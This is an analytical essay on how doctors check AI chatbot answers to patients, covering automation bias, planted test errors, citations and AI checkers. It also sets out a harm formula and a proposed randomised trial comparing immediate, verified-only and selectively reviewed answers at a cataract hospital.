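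Researchers noticed early on that AI drafts influence what doctors say as well as how they say it. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the 2024 study of six Boston oncologists and GPT-4, the doctors' replies became more alike when they worked from drafts. A passage quoted in MHAOnline's *Patients Not Told AI Drafted Messages From Their Doctors* suggests that the doctors may have adopted the model's assessment instead of using the draft to phrase their own. Some of the drafts were dangerous, so the greater consistency was not necessarily an improvement.

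There is also evidence that clinicians catch errors. According to *For the record*, a review of AI in clinical documentation, human review cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those clinicians could often compare the note with their memory of the conversation, which is easier than checking advice about a patient they barely know. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was much weaker or absent in studies where experts did tasks that matched their real work. Many of the studies that found strong automation bias used online workers with little reason to care about the result.

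Clinicians may also be more likely to miss omissions than other errors. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used an AI checker to compare drafts that Stanford clinicians had used with drafts they had discarded. The used drafts averaged 0.27 errors and the discarded ones 0.69, so the clinicians were clearly filtering. They seldom used drafts with the wrong patient's name or data. But failure to tell a patient to seek more urgent care was 1.1 percentage points more common in the used drafts. Clinicians used only 132 of the 1,570 drafts, so that difference amounts to one or two messages and could easily be chance, though it fits the observation in *For the record* that omissions are harder to spot because the reader has to think of what is missing.

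### What a tick is worth when errors are rare

Late in the CataractBot pilot, one doctor said the answers had improved: "I am mostly just saying yes." The doctor meant this as praise, but doctors who approve most answers can easily stop reading them.

Suppose a doctor checks 100 answers a day at 20 seconds each, which takes 33 minutes. If 2% of the answers are wrong, there will be two errors on an average day and none on about one day in eight. The table compares this with a weaker bot that gets 15% wrong. It covers two cases, one where the doctor catches 90% of errors and one where the doctor catches about a third, as the physicians did in Biro and colleagues' experiment.

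| | 15% wrong, doctor catches 90% | 2% wrong, doctor catches 90% | 2% wrong, doctor catches a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors before the check | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| Errors the doctor catches | 13.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Wrong answers that get a tick | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Minutes of checking per error caught | 2.5 | 19 | 50 |

A patient is about as safe with a weak bot and an attentive doctor as with a strong bot and an inattentive one. In the second case, almost all of the safety comes from the bot, because 98% of its answers would be right without the doctor's check and 98.7% with it. A patient who waits three hours for that check gains very little, and the hospital uses 50 minutes of a doctor's time for each error caught. If the doctor stayed attentive, the check would be far more valuable, because only one answer in 500 would be wrong.

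It is uncertain whether attention falls this far. About 22% of the drafts in Biro and colleagues' experiment were faulty, as were 30% of the radiologists' later suggestions, so neither study tested errors as rare as 2%. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of health professionals, suggests that attention does decline. Respondents said they verified about 70% of AI-drafted text on average. Those who trusted the tools more checked less of it, and those who had run into errors checked more. As a bot improves, its reviewers have more reason to trust it and see fewer errors that would prompt them to check. At Sankara, seven staff members may have corrected as few as 21 factual errors in 24 weeks, an average of three each.

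### Planting test errors

A hospital can check whether its doctors are still reading closely by planting errors. It could add two wrong answers to each day's 100 without telling the doctor which ones they were, using invented patients so that no real patient would receive them. The doctor would see twice as many errors as before, which might help maintain attention. After 20 days the hospital would have 40 results. If the doctor had caught 30, the true catch rate would probably lie between 60% and 86%, which is precise enough to tell an attentive doctor from an inattentive one.

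The survey found that seeing errors was correlated with checking more, which is encouraging but doesn't show that one causes the other. A doctor who spots an obvious planted error may learn to look for planted errors, so they should resemble real ones, including omissions and wrong digits. The hospital would also have to keep them out of the knowledge base.

### Showing sources

CataractBot tells doctors which documents it used for each answer. Sources should make checking easier, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In the study of 46 physicians, when the model was right and the physician had been wrong, the physician accepted the correction 34% of the time without a citation and 77% with one. When the model was wrong and the physician had been right, the share who resisted the model's answer fell from 92% without a citation to 35% with one.

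By these figures, citations improve accuracy overall if the model is right in more than 57% of such disagreements. A good model would usually exceed that threshold. But a hospital pays for a check mainly to catch the cases in which the model is wrong, and in those cases citations greatly reduced accuracy. The questions with and without citations may have differed in other ways, so the true effect could be smaller. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explaining a recommendation also sometimes increases trust in wrong advice and does not consistently reduce automation bias.

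Showing the doctor the exact sentence behind an answer would probably help more than naming the document, because the doctor could compare the sentence with the answer in seconds. This comparison would not have caught the wrong phone number, because the error was in the source.

### A second reviewer, human or AI

If two doctors each catch a third of the errors independently, together they miss 44%, compared with 67% for one doctor. That is a modest gain for twice the work, and it disappears if both doctors miss the same errors. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly argues that pairing clinicians with language models improves safety only if the two do not fail on the same cases for the same reasons.

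In CataractBot, a senior surgeon reviews corrections each evening but sees only the answers that a colleague has already rejected. If the first doctor wrongly taps "Yes", the answer never reaches the spreadsheet the surgeon reviews. The escalation doctor doesn't provide a second opinion either, because only the first reply from the two doctors counts. Sankara could make better use of the senior surgeon's time by adding a random sample of approved answers to the review, with the colleague's verdict hidden.

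An AI checker costs much less, and two studies give some indication of how well it works. The Stanford checker examined each draft alongside up to five similar past messages and the clinicians' replies. On 100 drafts, it found 58% of the specific errors that a physician had identified, twice as many as it found without the past messages. The physician agreed with fewer than half of the errors it flagged. It was especially weak on local procedures, which staff often know but haven't written down.

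Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted errors in 416 records of AI agents working with patient files and tested whether six open-weight models could find them. Given only the agent's final answer, the models flagged 56% of the correct cases as unsafe. Even with more information, wrongly reported clinical values were the hardest errors to detect. But the models combined with a rule-based program that could read the full patient record caught 97% of the planted errors. CataractBot has no access to records, but a simple program of this kind could check every phone number in an answer against the hospital's official list more reliably than a surgeon could.

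An AI checker may also affect what doctors do with the answers it doesn't flag. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) studied 259 clinicians deciding how to treat acute respiratory failure. Wrong AI predictions made their decisions worse, and withholding those predictions reversed much of this effect. But when predictions were withheld, clinicians left more patients undertreated than when they worked without AI, perhaps because they found the absence of a prediction reassuring. This increase in undertreatment appeared only in clinicians new to AI. Similarly, a doctor who sees warnings on five answers out of 100 may stop reading the other 95. The hospital could reduce this risk by showing the warnings only after the doctor has tapped "Yes" or "No".

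### Effort, fear and time

In CataractBot, a surgeon can approve an answer with one tap but must type a correction on a phone to reject it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. *Editing with AI* found that surgeons took 50 seconds on average to edit a draft and 52 seconds to write an answer from scratch, so drafts saved little time unless surgeons used them unedited. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary details in drafts can add to physicians' editing.

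Sankara could let doctors dictate corrections. Ramjee and colleagues had limited doctors to text, which one doctor felt limited how thorough they could be. *Editing with AI* recommends voice input, but it also suggests requiring doctors to justify their edits, which would make rejecting an answer even more work. It would be better to occasionally ask doctors why they answered "Yes".

Doctors who are nervous about the written record may read more closely, but they can also write answers that protect themselves and do little for the patient. About 9% of the pilot's corrections told the patient to visit the hospital. Some of those visits were surely necessary, but at least one attendant thought the trip was a waste of time. Some of ASHABot's midwives didn't answer at all because they feared looking ignorant on the record. Hospitals that plant errors or audit approvals should therefore use the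 results to improve the system, not to discipline doctors, and should tell doctors this in advance.

Giving doctors protected time to check answers, instead of leaving them to do it over lunch, would reduce the number of answers that nobody checks. But doctors with enough time might still skim, and it is unclear how much time pressure affects their reliance on AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, describes earlier findings on time pressure and automation bias as mixed, with an effect that may depend on the task.

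A daily limit on checks has even less evidence behind it, but it would give doctors more time for each risky answer. The doctor who spends 33 minutes on 100 answers could instead spend 80 seconds on each of the 25 riskiest, which is long enough to open the file of a patient who asks about a blood thinner and find out why they take it. The other 75 answers would go out unchecked or wait until the next day, so a limit makes sense only if the hospital can identify the riskiest 25. Hospitals can also avoid creating needless work. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* reports that the software at one New York health system drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80% that got no response.

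## Weighing the designs: a worked calculation and a direct trial

A simple formula can compare the harm from immediate answers with the harm from making patients wait. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured some of its inputs and the values below are assumptions.

| Symbol | Meaning | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| e | Share of AI answers with a harmful error | 5% | 5% |
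| a | Share of patients who act before the clinician's check | 30% | 30% |
| m | Share of errors the clinician misses | 20% | 20% |
| s | Share of patients who go elsewhere when made to wait | 30% | 5% |
| o | Share of answers found elsewhere with a harmful error | 10% | 10% |
| D | Share of questions where the delay itself does harm | 0% | 0% |

### Deriving the formula

In the first case, 1,000 questions produce 50 AI answers with a harmful error. The doctor misses 10 of them, and in the hybrid design all 10 patients come to harm whether they act before or after the doctor's review. The doctor catches the other 40, but 12 of those patients (30%) have already acted on the answer. The hybrid design therefore harms 22 people.

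In the verified-only design, the same 10 missed errors would get through if everybody waited. But 300 people go elsewhere, and their risk of a harmful error rises from 1%, the share the doctor misses, to 10%. That adds 27 harmed people, for a total of 37, not counting any harm from the delay itself.

The 10 missed errors are in both totals, so they cancel out. That leaves 12 people harmed by late corrections against 27 harmed by outside advice, plus the harm from delay. In symbols, the hybrid design does less harm when

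e × a × (1 − m) < s × (o − e × m) + D

As percentages, the two sides are 1.2% and 2.7%, which favours the hybrid.

In the second case, only 50 people go elsewhere, which adds 4.5 harmed people instead of 27. The right side falls to 0.45%, so the verified-only design does less harm, with 14.5 people harmed against 22 under the hybrid. The hybrid would do less harm only if the delay itself harmed more than 7.5 people in 1,000 (D above 0.75%). If the delay harms no one and the other inputs stay the same, the designs tie when about 13% of patients go elsewhere.

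Selective review does no better than the hybrid on this measure. When the AI answers alone, all 50 harmful errors stay uncorrected, whereas a late check would have stopped some of them. The advantage of selective review is that it saves clinicians' time, which the formula doesn't include.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table halves and doubles each input of the first case in turn. It shows how many more people per 1,000 the verified-only design harms than the hybrid. With the original inputs, the difference is 15.

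| Input | Halved | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Share who go elsewhere (s) | 1.5 | 42 |
| Error rate of outside advice (o) | 0 | 45 |
| Error rate of the AI (e) | 22.5 | 0 |
| Share who act before the check (a) | 21 | 3 |
| Share of errors the clinician misses (m) | 15 | 15 |

The two inputs about outside advice matter most and are among the least certain. The hybrid does better in the first case only because outside advice is assumed to be twice as bad as the bot's. That assumption is hard to defend now that waiting patients can ask a strong general chatbot, except perhaps on questions about local practice. If outside advice were as accurate as the bot's, the designs would tie.

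The doctor's miss rate makes no difference in the first case because the share of patients who act early happens to equal the share who go elsewhere. In the second case, if doctors missed two-thirds of errors, as physicians did in one small experiment with planted mistakes, the verified-only design's lead would shrink from 7.5 people per 1,000 to fewer than two.

Better models also improve the chatbots that patients consult elsewhere, so they don't automatically favour the hybrid. But they don't reduce the harm from delay. If both error rates in the second case fell by four-fifths, to 1% and 2%, the hybrid would be the better design if delay harmed more than 1.5 people in 1,000, rather than 7.5. So as AI becomes more accurate, the choice depends more on whether delay harms patients.

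The formula counts a needless scare and a lost eye as the same harm. It assumes that people who go elsewhere never see the doctor's answer in time, which makes the verified-only design look worse than it is. It also assumes that people in the hybrid design never look elsewhere, although some of CataractBot's users did. It leaves out cases where doctors change a right answer to a wrong one. Finally, it treats the inputs as independent, but people who act early tend to have urgent questions, and the AI's answers to those may be wrong more often than average.

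Two of the inputs have some evidence behind them. Staff at Sankara corrected factual errors in about 1% of the answers they judged, so an error rate of 5% is probably too high for a bot like CataractBot. Experiments give a wide range of miss rates. But nobody has counted how many patients act before the check or go elsewhere while they wait, and a hospital can't get those numbers without trying both designs.

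### The call for a comparison

In their discussion of the CataractBot pilot, Ramjee and colleagues proposed a study comparing the hybrid with "a fully asynchronous system delivering only verified answers". They warned that long waits might discourage people from using the verified-only system, but did not specify what to measure or how many patients the study would need.

In the journal article on the larger deployment, Sachdeva and colleagues instead recommend larger randomised trials, acknowledging that without a control group they could not fully assess CataractBot's effect on patient satisfaction or staff workload. These trials would compare the bot with existing ways of supporting patients, such as phone calls. They would show whether the bot is worth having, but not when it should release its answers.

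Searches of the medical and computing literature up to December 2026 found no trial comparing the two designs. Microsoft's page on its health chatbots, last modified in May 2026, doesn't mention one either. A registry could still list a planned trial that hasn't been publicized.

### The nearest studies

Some trials have varied when the AI gives its opinion, but to doctors rather than patients. *From Tool to Teammate* randomised 70 American physicians to consult an AI either before or after forming their own view of written cases. Six didn't follow the instructions on every case, all in the group told to form their own view first. The researchers rightly kept them in the analysis, since doctors in a real clinic would take the same shortcut. A trial of chatbots should likewise keep patients in the verified-only group who give up and ask ChatGPT, because their impatience is part of what the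 trial needs to measure.

*Editing with AI* has a proper comparison, but of ways to write an answer, and no patient was waiting for any of the answers.

Most studies of AI replies to patients don't measure what a patient does before the reply arrives. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, found that most studies had people rate answers the AI had written, and that none followed patients over time or through repeated exchanges. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that studies of drafted portal replies commonly measure message length and how much clinicians edit the drafts.

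Researchers have also randomised real patients to chatbots, so a trial of this kind is practical. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of a chatbot for patients about to see a specialist. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), 802 American adults used either a chatbot designed to prepare them for an appointment or a basic one built on the same model. Clinicians judged the preparation comprehensive in 67% of sessions with the specially designed chatbot and 51% of sessions with the basic one. But the clinicians' ratings were not significantly correlated with the patients' own, so a trial that collected ratings only from clinicians or only from patients would miss what the others noticed.

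The registered trials with patients most like Sankara's don't vary when a clinician checks the answers. The study of Dora, the AI that telephones people after cataract surgery, has only one arm, according to the ISRCTN registry. *Effectiveness of an Interactive Consulting System to Enhance Patients' Decision-making* (2023), listed in Epistemonikos, is a randomised trial comparing a chatbot with printed booklets for people deciding about cataract treatment.

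According to the listing site TrialX, a trial in Kolkata has each patient see both a nurse with an AI tool and a physician, in random order. Another listing site, DecenTrialz, shows the trial as recruiting. Having everyone try both versions requires fewer participants, but it would work badly for comparing immediate answers with verified-only ones. Patients who have had instant answers for a week may be less willing to wait the next week. They may also have had their operation by then.

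### What the trial would compare

The trial needs a hybrid arm, a verified-only arm and a selective-review arm. All three should use the same model, knowledge base and medical staff, so that only the timing and extent of checking differ. The nightly corrections should go into the shared knowledge base, or one arm's answers will improve faster than another's.

For the comparison to be fair, the holding message in the verified-only arm should tell patients when to expect the surgeon's reply. For selective review, the hospital could adapt the sorting method used by Included Health, an American company that piloted a GPT-4 assistant with half of its patients between June and August 2025. The company's software sorted conversations into standard, high-risk and emergency. In the hospital's trial, the bot would answer standard questions on its own and hold high-risk ones for a doctor.

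Each patient and their attendants should be in the same arm, because they read each other's messages. The software should assign them when their first question arrives, because many people enrolled in the larger study by Sachdeva and colleagues never asked anything, and how the bot answers can't affect them.

Deciding whether to randomise patients or doctors is harder. If each doctor has patients in every arm and can see who is still waiting, the doctor will probably answer those patients first. The verified-only design would then look faster than it would be if a whole hospital used it, and the hybrid would look slower. Hiding the arm from doctors prevents this, but then they wouldn't know which patients have no answer, as they would in a real verified-only system. The trial could hide the arm for the first half and reveal it for the second.

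Randomising doctors avoids the problem, since each doctor would work in only one way, but it needs far more patients. The habits doctors pick up from AI may not carry over much from one patient to another anyway. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a field experiment that gave some patients a chatbot, found no sign that the chatbot changed how doctors treated their other patients, at least at the level of use in the experiment.

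### What it would measure

The main outcome should be whether a patient acts on wrong advice from any source before a clinician corrects it. This puts the hybrid's uncorrected errors on the same scale as the bad advice that patients find elsewhere while waiting. Researchers could message people the day after they ask a question to find out what they did and where else they looked. These messages might make people more careful, so every arm should get them equally often. Doctors who don't know which arm a patient was in could judge whether the action was wrong and how much harm it could have done. Two doctors would rate each case, as in *Editing with AI*.

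The hospital can measure some outcomes without relying on memory. It can count phone calls, which staff expected instant answers to reduce, and operations postponed because the patient ate or took a tablet at the wrong time. Serious eye infections are too rare for a trial of this size to compare, but the hospital should still record every one.

Researchers should ask separately about trust in the bot's unverified answers, its verified answers and the surgeon, both before and after a correction. They should also check whether people follow the surgeon's advice. In *Directional AI Advice*, patients with chatbot access were less satisfied overall and less inclined to follow medical advice. Their rate of diagnostic testing was still 1.6 percentage points higher in the months after the experiment, so a few weeks of follow-up could miss longer-term effects.

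The software can log how many seconds clinicians spend on each check and at what time of day, because two designs may take the same total time but one may require doctors to do the checks in the evening.

### How many people it would need

Imagine that 5% of patients act on wrong advice in one arm and 3% in the other. If each person asks about six questions, 5% per person means less than 1% per question, which is plausible for a bot like CataractBot. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. Those standards give a multiplier of 7.85, and the number of people per arm is

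7.85 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.97) ÷ (0.05 − 0.03)² ≈ 1,500

A two-arm trial therefore needs about 3,000 people, and a three-arm trial about 4,500. If the true rates were half as high, at 2.5% and 1.5%, each arm would need about 3,100 people.

The larger CataractBot study had 318 users. If researchers had split them into two arms of 159, they would have expected about eight people to act on wrong advice in one arm and five in the other, and would have had only about a 15% chance of detecting the difference. But Sankara now has enough patients for a larger trial. Ho and Jain report more than 3,000 across three hospitals in the previous 9 to 12 months, so two arms would take about a year to fill.

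These numbers assume that the trial randomises people individually. Counting one outcome per family deals with relatives who share a phone or an answer, though the trial would then need 1,500 families per arm. Randomising by doctor requires more people, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar results. If each doctor has 150 patients and just 1% of the variation in outcomes comes from the doctor, the trial needs about two and a half times as many people, or roughly 3,700 patients and 25 doctors per arm. Ho and Jain mention just over 20 doctors in total, and with 10 per arm, no number of patients would be enough. Sankara should therefore randomise families and accept some uncertainty about how doctors respond.

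A much smaller trial could estimate the missing values in the formula. Looking elsewhere is far more common than acting on wrong advice, so a trial would need only about 120 people per arm to detect a difference between 30% and 15%. If the 24-week deployment had given half its users verified answers only, it would have had enough users to test the prediction that led its designers to show unverified answers. A hospital could run this smaller trial first and skip the large one if hardly anyone looked elsewhere or acted early.

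### Safety rules

Patients in every arm should immediately get the same prewritten instructions for emergencies, because we already know that a person with sudden loss of vision should not wait for a surgeon to verify an answer. In the verified-only arm, any question still unanswered after a set time should go to a doctor on duty, and patients should have a phone number that somebody answers.

The unchecked answers also need monitoring, as earlier studies have done. For example, the Boston study of AMIE by Brodeur and colleagues had preset rules for stopping a chat. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review, describes how clinicians supervised every reply from the therapy chatbot Therabot and stepped in when it gave medical advice. Most of the other studies in that review reported no human monitoring.

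However, a monitor who fixes every mistake within minutes would turn the hybrid into live supervision, and the trial would no longer test the design that hospitals want to use. The monitor should intervene only when an answer could cause serious harm, and leave other mistakes to the usual check. Researchers should report the results both with and without counting each intervention as a patient who acted on wrong advice, since some of those patients would have waited for the check before acting. At Sankara's rate of questions, 3,000 people in the hybrid and selective arms would receive about 17,000 answers. Reading them at 20 seconds each would take fewer than 100 hours in total, though somebody would have to be on duty whenever patients were asking questions.

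An independent committee should review the results as they come in and be able to close any arm. It should watch the verified-only arm as closely as the others, because harm to a patient who is waiting for an answer won't appear in the logs as a wrong answer.
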